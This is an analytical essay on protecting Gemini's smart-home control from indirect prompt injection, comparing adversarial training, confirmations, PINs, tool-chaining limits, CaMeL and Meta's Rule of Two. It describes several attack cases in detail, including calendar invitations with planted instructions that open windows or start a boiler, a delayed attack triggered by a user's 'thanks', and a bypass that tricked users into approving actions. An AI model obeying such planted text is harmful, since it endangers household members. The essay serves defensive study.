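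The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues found that models which follow instructions better can be easier to attack, so the training may have helped more than the table suggests. They also report that the training caused no noticeable loss of ability elsewhere. Their evidence includes a high score on a public leaderboard, but they give no score for a version of Gemini 2.5 without the training.

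Shi and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 on a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks written for Gemini 2.0. The attacks had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0, but they worked 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had relied on this test alone.

Nasr and colleagues found an even larger gap in MetaSecAlign, another defence based on training. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the adaptive search raised the rate to 96%. Training teaches a model to resist the attacks its developers have thought of, and there is no good way to measure how well it resists others.

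In its public announcement, *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), Google DeepMind calls Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family to date and says that hardening "significantly boosted" the models' ability to ignore injected instructions. It leaves out the 94.6% figure but acknowledges that no model is completely immune and that the aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive.

Combining defences seems to help. With the Warning added to Gemini 2.5, TAP's success rate in the calendar test fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. TAP's rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 with the Warning alone, so the Warning probably accounts for most of the drop. Nasr and colleagues are less optimistic about adding layers, because their attacks still succeeded against several guardrails combined. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. This matters in a home, where the attacker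 may be an angry acquaintance with no special training.

### From a new attack to new training data

Defences that learn from known attacks need a steady supply of new ones, and *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google collects them. Google's staff attack its products, and automated systems generate and refine more attacks. Outside researchers report flaws for rewards or find them at live hacking events, and Google also follows attacks published elsewhere.

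Google's security teams reproduce each new attack, check that it isn't a duplicate and add it to a central catalogue. A system called Simula then generates synthetic variants of it. For an invitation that starts a boiler, the variants might change the wording or the device. Google retrains its classifiers on some of the variants and tests them on others it has held back. It also uses new attack data to revise the instructions given to its model-based defences and to harden Gemini itself. Because retraining takes time, Google can block a known text pattern with a simple matching rule in the meantime.

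Google tests a new defence by simulating attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with the defence switched on and then off. This is sensible because it tests the whole product, not just the model. But Gavish doesn't give the results. He says hardening has reduced the success rate of attacks but doesn't give the rate before or after. His only number is a 75% increase in the generation of synthetic data, which doesn't measure how well Gemini resists attacks. He also doesn't mention tests involving Google Home.

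The held-back variants come from the same catalogue and generator as the training examples, so a classifier that recognises them may still miss a new kind of attack. Google's human and automated attackers should find some of these attacks, but there will always be a delay between an attack's invention and its addition to the catalogue.

The Gray Swan study, conducted outside Google, found that 16% of the reused attacks worked on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. That test was also static, however. DeepMind's static test of Gemini 2.5 produced a similar figure, 18%, but an adaptive attack later succeeded against the same model 94.6% of the time.

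## Asking the user before a device acts

If planted text gets past the filters and misleads the model, user confirmation can still stop the attack. With user confirmation, the assistant asks for the user's explicit approval before it carries out an action, such as sending a command to a device. This can work only if the user understands the question.

### From command to approval

Google's *Secondary User Verification* instructions explain how makers of smart-home devices can require a yes-or-no acknowledgement or a PIN before a device acts. Google wrote them for the older Google Assistant, but they show how an approval can apply to only one action.

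Suppose a user asks an assistant to dim the living-room light, and the light's maker requires an acknowledgement. The assistant sends the maker's server a command that identifies the light and sets its brightness to 12. The server replies that an acknowledgement is required, without dimming the light. The assistant asks, "Are you sure?" If the user says yes, the assistant resends the command with an added field recording that the user agreed, and the server dims the light. Because the approval is part of that command, it doesn't authorise the assistant to do anything else.

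The device maker decides when the assistant asks for confirmation. For example, a door could require confirmation only when the owner's key fob isn't nearby. The question can include details the user left out. If someone asks to switch an air conditioner to heating, the assistant can ask whether they want 28 degrees. It asks aloud on a speaker and in writing on a screen.

The server has to rely on the assistant's report that the user said yes. If the model that read the planted text also writes that report, the check gives little protection. Ordinary program code should therefore display the question, record the answer and release only the command the user saw. A PIN gives better protection because the server can check it, and a stranger who sends an invitation normally doesn't know it.

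### What Google extended to devices in 2025

In June 2025, Google illustrated its confirmation system with an example in which a user asks Gemini to delete everything on their calendar for a particular Saturday. Gemini finds three events, shows their details and waits for approval before deleting them.

In its full statement to Nassi and colleagues that month, Google went further and said Gemini now required explicit approval for potentially risky operations involving Workspace data, "cross-application interactions, or device control". A boiler command that originates in a calendar invitation involves both cross-application interaction and device control.

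Google said that asking the user first prevents unintended actions, but it does so only if the user refuses them. Google didn't say which devices it considers risky. Lights may not be among them, since Droid Life's *Now Everyone Can Control Smart Home Devices With Gemini App* reports that Google treats them as "non-sensitive" and lets people control them from a locked phone.

Neither statement describes what a user sees before a device acts. The calendar example lists what Gemini is about to delete but not where the request came from. The source was unnecessary there because the user had just made the request, but in an attack it is the most useful thing the user could learn.

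By April 2026, Gavish counted user confirmation among Google's deterministic defences, which follow fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. Google can change these defences by updating the settings of a central policy engine, without retraining a model, so it should be quick to add a confirmation for a newly discovered attack. However, Gavish was writing about Workspace and didn't say whether the same engine covers Google Home.

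### A window command with and without a clear question

A user might ask Gemini about tomorrow's meetings, hear that the dentist is at two, and say thanks. Text planted in another calendar event could then cause the model to make a request to open the bedroom window.

Without a confirmation, the program passes the command on and the window opens. The user may find out only when the room gets cold.

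A vague confirmation isn't much better. If Gemini asks "Shall I go ahead?", the user will probably assume the question is about the calendar and say yes. The program then has its explicit approval, although the user never knowingly approved opening a window.

A clear confirmation would be a phone message such as "Open the bedroom window? You didn't ask for this. It may come from a calendar event sent by [sender's address]." The buttons would be "Open window" and "Keep closed". The user knows they never mentioned a window, and can use the address to find the invitation and delete it. If the user doesn't respond, the window stays closed.

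The program can keep a list of the outside content that Gemini has retrieved, but it can't easily tell which sentence influenced the model. Nassi and colleagues propose a comparison that might help. The assistant would work out its response with and without the outside content, and would ask the user for confirmation if the results differed. If the window command disappeared when the program removed the calendar text, the calendar would be the likely source.

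For the invitation attack, the program would also have to remove text from the earlier turn, because the user's "thanks" retrieves nothing new. The comparison would take roughly twice as much computation, and a model's responses can vary between runs for unimportant reasons. The researchers suggest the method but don't test it.

### Why a "yes" may not mean much

SafeBreach later showed that a user could satisfy Gemini's check without understanding what they had approved. The company reported the problem in August 2025, and Google confirmed a mitigation that November. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* gives the same timeline. SafeBreach published its research in June 2026, the same month as the OECD's entry, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026).

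Even a well-designed confirmation question loses its value if people see it too often. If Gemini confirmed every device command, a household that gives 20 a day would answer 7,300 questions a year. In almost every home, the right answer would always be yes. After a few weeks, most people would probably approve the questions without reading them, and a single careless approval could let an attacker's command through.

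Nassi and colleagues argue that a product shouldn't depend on users to make up for its vulnerabilities, since most users aren't security experts. They are discussing permissions, but the argument applies equally to confirmations, which they still recommend. To guard against prompt injection, Google advises users to heed warnings, avoid suspicious links and be careful with shared content. Its advice doesn't mention checking which device a confirmation names.

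Asking the user to confirm every light command would also make the assistant tiresome to use. In its April 2026 release notes, Google announced that it had cut the delay for lights and plugs by up to 1.5 seconds, which is less time than a confirmation question and its answer would take. Google also listed fewer "unnecessary questions" as an improvement, but this refers to Gemini's difficulty in telling new commands from follow-ups, not to security checks.

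The following month Google expanded the range of actions people could combine in one command. Someone can now ask Gemini to lower the blinds, dim the lights, set a timer and start a podcast. Confirming each action separately would be tedious. A single question could list all four, but people would be more likely to miss an unwanted action in a long list.

Routines have a similar problem because their names may reveal little about what they do. A confirmation prompt that showed only the name "Good night" wouldn't remind the user that the routine closes the shutters and turns down the heating.

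A better rule would be to ask only when the user's own words don't account for the command. DeepMind's user instruction classifier made this comparison. This rule would interrupt people much less often but would be harder to apply to indirect requests. For example, Google offers "The sun is too bright in the living room" as a way to close the blinds, and the program would need to recognise that as a request to move them.

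Confirmation is also weaker on a speaker without a screen. Users can't reread a spoken question, and few people would want to listen to the sender's full email address. Gemini for Home has a setting called Continued Conversation, which Google says keeps it listening for a few seconds after an answer, so a child or a guest might be the one who says yes. Google could send the question to the account holder's phone instead. That would be reasonable for opening a window, but very annoying if it happened whenever someone wanted to turn on a lamp.

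### PINs for doors, garages and windows

For some devices, Google rather than the manufacturer decides which check to use. To get a product certified, the manufacturer must require a PIN for unlocking a lock, disarming an alarm, turning a camera on or off, or opening or closing a door, garage, gate or window. Google also requires a PIN for certain changes to a router.

The rules are much looser for heating and appliances. The only compulsory acknowledgement in the list is for temperature settings on air conditioners in Japan, so the maker of a boiler switch or a light doesn't have to ask the user anything. Makers can add other acknowledgements, and Google's *Enhance and secure your Cloud-to-cloud integrations* shows developers how to require a spoken yes before a washing machine starts.

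The PIN rule for windows adds to the doubt about what moved in the 2025 demonstration. Any device certified as a window should need a PIN, and Gemini's phone app won't complete a security action that needs one. Shutters don't need a PIN, so Wired's description of shutters rolling up fits the current rules better than the paper's description of windows opening. The paper could still be right if the device was set up as another type, or if Google's rules were different in early 2025.

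Google had limited Gemini's control of sensitive devices before the study began. In *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, Willison (2024) noted in November that Gemini's new smart-home connection excluded some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. He took this as a sign that Google had given prompt injection at least some thought, and predicted that researchers would soon have fun testing the devices it did allow. Nassi and colleagues sent Google their report less than four months later.

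The exclusion has annoyed some users. In a Google support forum post titled *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, ElPell complained that they could no longer open a garage door by speaking to a watch while cycling home. A Google community specialist, moralesvicente, replied that Gemini blocks actions that could compromise home security, and suggested opening the garage from the Google Home app or switching back to the older Assistant.

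Unlocking a door through Google's Home app is safer than doing it through Gemini. The owner unlocks the door by tapping its tile, and the app can store the passcode so the owner doesn't have to enter it each time. Because the owner has to choose the door, a planted instruction in a Gemini conversation can't unlock it.

How Google's speakers handle locks is less clear. The lock maker Nuki says on a help page that people can't currently lock or unlock its products by voice through Google Home because of the switch to Gemini and the PIN requirement, but the page still lists voice commands for locking. Yale's *Integrating with Google Home* says Google Home will ask for a PIN and then unlock the door. Yale's instructions may describe the older Assistant, so both companies could be right.

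Amazon's Alexa can unlock doors by voice, and companies that connect locks to it describe a PIN check. According to Alarm.com's *Enable secure commands*, customers must first allow security-sensitive commands, and then need a four-digit PIN to unlock a door, open a garage or disarm an alarm. eufy's *How to unlock the Smart Lock R20* describes the same PIN check. When Amazon introduced voice unlocking, Consumer Reports found that it was off by default and that Alexa disabled it after three wrong PINs. That limit would have stopped the PIN guessing in the earlier laser study.

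In *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant*, Homey leaves more to the owner, who turns on the protection and selects the devices it covers. The home-security company SimpliSafe takes the strictest approach, stating in *Can I use Amazon Alexa or Google Assistant* that its lock won't accept unlock commands from either assistant.

| Platform | Actions covered | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Google's rules for device makers | Unlocking; disarming; moving doors, garages, gates and windows; turning cameras on or off | PIN |
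| Gemini phone app | Security actions that need a PIN | Gemini refuses and directs the user to the Home app |
| Alexa through Alarm.com | Unlocking; opening a garage; disarming | Four-digit PIN, after the owner enables the commands |
| Homey with Google Assistant | Locks, alarms and garage doors that the owner selects | Four-digit PIN |
| SimpliSafe with Alexa or Google Assistant | Unlocking | No voice unlocking; the owner uses the app, a keypad or the lock itself |

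These checks mostly guard against the wrong person speaking. janthadeus, another Google community specialist, explained that Google blocked voice unlocking on its Nest × Yale lock so that an unauthorised person couldn't open the door. The instructions from Alarm.com, Homey and SimpliSafe don't cover commands from planted text. Google is the only one of these vendors to address such commands directly, in its statement to Nassi and colleagues.

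A PIN should still help against a calendar attack, because the attacker would have to know it or get the user to enter it. But people nearby can overhear a spoken PIN, and Schlage, another lock maker, advises customers to change theirs regularly. Schlage also says Alexa routines can include unlocking, but doesn't say whether Alexa asks for the PIN when the routine runs. If Alexa doesn't ask, anything that can start the routine can unlock the door.

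### Countdown, notice and undo

Nassi and colleagues also suggest that the assistant show a countdown with a cancel button just before it acts, then tell the user what it has done and offer a way to reverse it.

A countdown is less of a nuisance than a confirmation because the user doesn't have to respond to genuine commands. But if nobody is looking at the phone, the window opens when the countdown ends, whereas a confirmation would keep it shut. The researchers recommend the countdown only as a last resort, for attacks that get past every other defence. They leave it out of their estimate of the remaining risk because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack.

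A notice after the action at least shortens the time before someone discovers it. Gemini for Home has a Home History page where, according to Google, users can review the commands and questions they have given. It is unclear how an action that nobody requested would appear there, and a person would have to suspect something before looking. Google Home also keeps a lock's activity records for up to 60 days, which might help show when a door opened but won't alert anyone at the time.

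A spoken announcement would be more useful when the account holder is out. Google describes audible alerts that the lock maker Kwikset developed to tell everyone in a household, including children and elderly people who may not have a phone to hand, the status of its locks. Kwikset didn't design them to catch planted commands, but if a speaker announced that the bedroom window was opening, a babysitter could get there faster than the account holder.

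The researchers' example of an undo control is a button that closes the windows after the assistant has opened them. Undo would work well for a boiler that had been running for ten minutes, or for shutters that opened in an empty room, but it can't reverse a fall, a scald or a burglary. Closing a motorised window remotely is also risky, because the person pressing the button may not be able to see whether a child has a hand on the frame.

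## Restricting what may follow outside content

An assistant can be safe from a planted instruction without recognising it. If Gemini couldn't operate a window after reading an invitation, the wording of the invitation wouldn't matter, and nobody would have to read a confirmation carefully. But the assistant would also be able to do less. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google, Microsoft and ETH Zurich, who recommend constraining agents so that they cannot solve "arbitrary tasks" and consider the loss of usefulness worthwhile.

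### Rules about which tools may follow which

Nassi and colleagues propose several restrictions, starting with isolating the agents. Each agent should keep its context private and share its output only with the orchestrator, and no agent other than the orchestrator should be able to start another. These precautions are sensible, but Gemini already had them when the researchers attacked it, and the planted title reached the orchestrator in the calendar agent's output.

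The researchers would also limit tool chaining, which means using one tool after another to answer a request. The orchestrator could start only one agent in each inference, which seems to mean each time the assistant works out a response. If an agent used several tools, the user would have to confirm every one after the first. The one-agent limit would stop an invitation from making Gemini read the calendar and open a window in a single response. It wouldn't stop the delayed attack, because each of its two turns involves only one agent, and it would block ordinary requests such as "tell me when my first meeting is and put the heating on".

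Another proposal is to bar the assistant from starting other agents once it has used a tool that brings in outside data. The researchers call this control flow integrity, a term from software security for keeping a program to permitted paths. They describe it in one passage as a ban and in another as a request for confirmation. The ban is safer because users can't approve a malicious action by mistake.

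The value of blocking sensitive tools after the assistant reads outside content depends on how long the block lasts. Rehberger's experiments suggest that Gemini already withheld these tools until the end of the turn, and the attack worked by delaying the action until the next turn. A block that lasted as long as the outside text stayed in the context would have stopped all three home attacks. But after asking about the day's meetings, a user would have to start a new conversation to turn off the kitchen light.

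Google could make an exception when the user's latest message names the device. Ordinary code could check for the name, so the exception would cover "turn off the kitchen light" but not "thanks" or "it's too dark in here." Recognizing the last one as a request would require a language model, and the rule would then depend on a model's judgement again.

Nassi and colleagues' proposal to compare the assistant's plans with and without the outside content has a similar problem. If a user asks Gemini to heat the house before the first meeting, the plan made without the calendar has no meeting time. The two plans would always differ, so the assistant would ask for confirmation every time. Comparing only the tools in each plan would avoid these confirmation requests but miss an invitation that changed the time.

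Google has adopted some restrictions of this kind. SafeBreach reports that after the 2025 study Google blocked tool chaining from planted text and delayed invocation, and that the old attack then failed every time its researcher tried it. In April 2026, Gavish described a central policy engine that holds Google's rules for tool chaining, "baseline tool calls", web addresses and confirmations. Gavish doesn't list the rules or explain how long a restriction lasts after Gemini reads outside text, so it is unclear how the rules would apply to an attack spread over two turns.

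### How CaMeL would handle a calendar question

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", determines which tools the assistant will use before any model reads outside content. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and admits he is somewhat partial to it because it builds on a design he proposed in 2023. In that design, a privileged model reads the user's request and plans which tools to use, but never sees outside content. A separate quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that content.

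Suppose a user asks "What's on my calendar tomorrow?" and one event title contains an instruction to open the bedroom window. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. The privileged model reads the question and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches tomorrow's events, has the quarantined model summarise them, and shows the summary to the user.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary program code, runs the first line and gets the events. It stores them with tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these record where a value came from and who may read it.
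3. The quarantined model reads the events, including the planted title, and writes the summary. The title may mislead it, but it has no tool that opens a window.
4. The interpreter tags the summary as derived from the events, checks that the rules allow the program to display it, and shows it to the user. The program ends.

The invite's title can't add a window command because the model that writes the commands never receives it. More precisely, outside data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the program follows, but it can't add a new one (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). The summary could still be false, for example by telling the user that the dentist had cancelled.

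Whether the delayed attack works depends on how the system handles the user's reply, because "thanks" calls for a new plan. If the developer gives the privileged model the text of the summary to help it interpret the reply, the planted title may reach that model. To keep the protection, the summary would have to remain a stored value that the privileged model can refer to but not read. The model could then handle "read me that again", but it might be unable to interpret a "yes" that answers a question in the summary.

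Gemini's division into agents creates another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent each their own copy of CaMeL, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Text planted in the applicant database did not change the plans of the orchestrator or the database agent. But the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as the user's instructions. The notification agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

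The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data to the next agent separately. In their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with a CaMeL for each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The gap therefore seems to have seldom mattered in those tests, but an attacker who knew about it could target it. A question about tomorrow's meetings wouldn't expose the gap in Gemini, because the plan never involves the Home agent.

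### Heating the house before the first meeting

The request "Warm up the house before my first meeting tomorrow" needs both the calendar and the heating. CaMeL's privileged model can still plan it from the user's words, by writing a program that would fetch the events, find the earliest start time, subtract an hour and schedule the heating. A planted event title couldn't add a window command to this program.

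An outsider could still choose when the heating comes on. An invitation to a meeting at 4 a.m. would make it start at 3 a.m., without containing any instruction to the assistant. CaMeL's tags exist partly for this problem. The interpreter knows that the start time came from an invitation, and a policy for the heating tool can allow or deny the command on that basis. Someone has to write that policy, and each choice has a drawback:

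| Policy for a heating time taken from the calendar | Effect on the 4 a.m. invitation | Effect on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it | The heating starts at 3 a.m. | No interruption |
| Allow it only for events the user created | The heating stays off | Fails when a colleague arranged the first meeting |
| Ask the user, showing the time and the sender | The heating stays off if the user notices | One more question on most working days |

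A wrong heating time does little harm, so allowing it might be reasonable. Opening a window would deserve a stricter policy, and a household with a dozen kinds of device would need to make many such decisions. The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, acknowledges that users have to specify and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through himself. Sensible defaults from Google would help, but Google can't know which colleagues a household trusts to control its heating.

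The tags also have to stay attached. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL against attacks that planted false data. In CaMeL's normal mode, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded because the software lost the "untrusted" tag when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's response. Extracting a meeting's start time is one such step. In strict mode, none of the attacks succeeded, though the researchers warn that complete policies are much harder to define in real settings.

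Restricting the form of the extracted value gives some protection even without a policy. In Willison's example, the quarantined model can return only an email address. A heating program could likewise accept only a time of day, so it would reject a sentence about windows. If the orchestrator passed only that time to the Home agent, injected instructions could not pass between the agents either.

CaMeL's privileged model can't plan actions in advance when only outside content specifies them. For example, a user might say "do whatever Maya's invitation says about the heating", and Maya might have written that the assistant should turn it on at six and close the blinds. Allowing the assistant to follow instructions in invitations could also let it follow instructions written by an attacker.

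### What CaMeL costs in tests

CaMeL's developers say it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. That fairly describes its security, but CaMeL completes fewer tasks. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put its completion rate at 67%, although their reference for this figure leads to an unrelated paper.

Later tests found that CaMeL reduced task completion by more. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while two competing systems completed 59 each. In *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), three newer models completed an average of 71.5% of AgentDojo tasks without a defence and 41.0% with CaMeL. Both papers promote a rival system, and the SecureClaw team ran CaMeL through an adapter that may have caused some of its failures. But neither team had an obvious reason to overstate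 CaMeL's security, and neither recorded a successful attack against it on AgentDojo. CaMeL helped much less on Agent-SafetyBench, a second benchmark in *EvoSafeHarness*, where an average of 15.9% of attacks succeeded with CaMeL and 17.2% without a defence.

AgentDojo may make CaMeL look more useful than it is. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing outside content. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this, for instance because a checkout page shows that the shopper must log in first.

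| Test | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, in *SecureClaw* | Not given | 29.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, three-model average in *EvoSafeHarness* | 71.5% | 41.0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn with Gemini 2.5 Pro, in Li and colleagues | 51.7% | 0% | 0% |

With three other models, Li and colleagues again found that the agents completed no tasks and let through no attacks, the same result as a program that did nothing. However, they chose only tasks that required replanning and told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which is how a cautious assistant would normally handle something unexpected. Some of the researchers had also developed DRIFT, a competing defence that starts with a plan but can approve changes to it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, DRIFT completed 36.7% of the tasks and let through 1.1% of the attacks.

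Neither benchmark includes household devices. CaMeL would probably have fewer drawbacks in a home, where people mostly give commands like "turn on the boiler" that need no outside content. Such commands also wouldn't need the quarantined model, which, as Tallam and Miller point out, roughly doubles the number of model calls. They estimate that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds, though they based this on the speed of GPT-4, an old model.

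Google hasn't made clear whether Gemini uses any of this. Gavish's account of its defences doesn't mention CaMeL.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler test than a custom interpreter. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
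- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act on its own. Its actions should at least require a person's approval or pass some other reliable check.

Gemini has all three when it is connected to a calendar and Google Home. Meta's rule would be satisfied if one session could read the calendar but not control devices, and another could control devices but had no invitations in its context. The user's "thanks" could not then trigger a device action from a planted title, because the session that controls devices would not contain that title. The heating request needs the calendar and the heating in the same session, so under the rule a person would have to approve it.

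Meta also suggests satisfying the rule by letting an email agent read messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. This suits a home poorly because the attacker may well be one of the victim's contacts.

In *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), Willison objected to a diagram in Meta's post that labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change things as "safe". He pointed out that this combination can do harm even without private data. One example would be an assistant that reads public restaurant listings and can open a window, unless its developer counts the home as a sensitive system. A member of Meta's team accepted the objection and said they had clarified the diagram.

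Meta describes the rule as a supplement to other precautions and warns that a user may blindly approve an action. Meta's examples are hypothetical, and it gives no test results. The rule is useful for noticing a dangerous combination while designing an assistant, but a household can't use it to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

### How much risk would remain

Nassi and colleagues estimated the risk that would remain if an assistant had isolated agents, limits on tool chaining, control flow integrity, comparison of plans, and simple checks on what agents receive and produce. They reasoned that an attacker would need deep knowledge of AI, a cluster of graphics processors, details of how the safeguards work, and several months of preparation to get past all of them.

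They rescored likelihood on the same six factors, where a higher score means an easier attack. The last column below gives a rough alternative based on SafeBreach's later findings.

| Factor | Before the defences | The researchers' estimate with defences | Alternative based on the later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
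| Knowledge | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Preparation time | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| User interaction | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.17 | 2.0 |
| Risk from opening windows | Critical | Medium | Very high |
| Risk from the boiler or lights | High | Low | High |

The researchers' average falls just within the "unlikely" band, which ends at 1.2. One more point on any factor would raise it to 1.33, which is "moderately likely". The rating for the windows would then rise from medium to high, and the ratings for the boiler and lights from low to medium.

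There are reasons to doubt the scores even without later evidence. The researchers tested none of the defences, and the home attacks had already succeeded against isolated agents. They also gave all five classes of attack the same six scores. Their table lists five defences against attacks that start another agent but only one, the limit on chaining, against misuse of a single agent's tools, so it is hard to see why both would end up equally unlikely. They also assume the attacker needs expertise, hardware and inside knowledge, though their own experiment had shown that these were unnecessary against the Gemini of early 2025.

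SafeBreach's later bypass supports only part of that assessment. Or Yair, one of the three researchers, got past Google's strengthened defences and operated home devices again. Paganini (2026) reports in *Fake Context Alignment* that Yair "spent months" on the work, which supports the score of 0 for preparation time. But Yair used trial and error, without inside knowledge, to work out how the safeguard behaved, and SafeBreach mentions no special hardware in its account.

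Yair's expertise could reasonably score 1, since few people know this kind of attack as well as he does. The average would then be 1.83, which is still "likely", and the ratings in the last column wouldn't change. Miggo's plain-language calendar attack of January 2026 also suggests that getting past Google's defences didn't require a cluster of processors, although the attack didn't control any devices.

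Neither result directly tests the researchers' estimate, because Google's defences differ from the five they assumed. Banning device commands while an outsider's message remained in the context might have stopped Yair's attack, but asking the user for confirmation might not have, since the attack got the user to say yes.

The score for preparation time also applies only to the first attacker. Anyone who copied a published method could prepare in a day. That would raise the score from 0 to 3 and the average to 2.5, which would return the windows to a critical rating. In Yair's case, Google had confirmed its fix before SafeBreach published the method.
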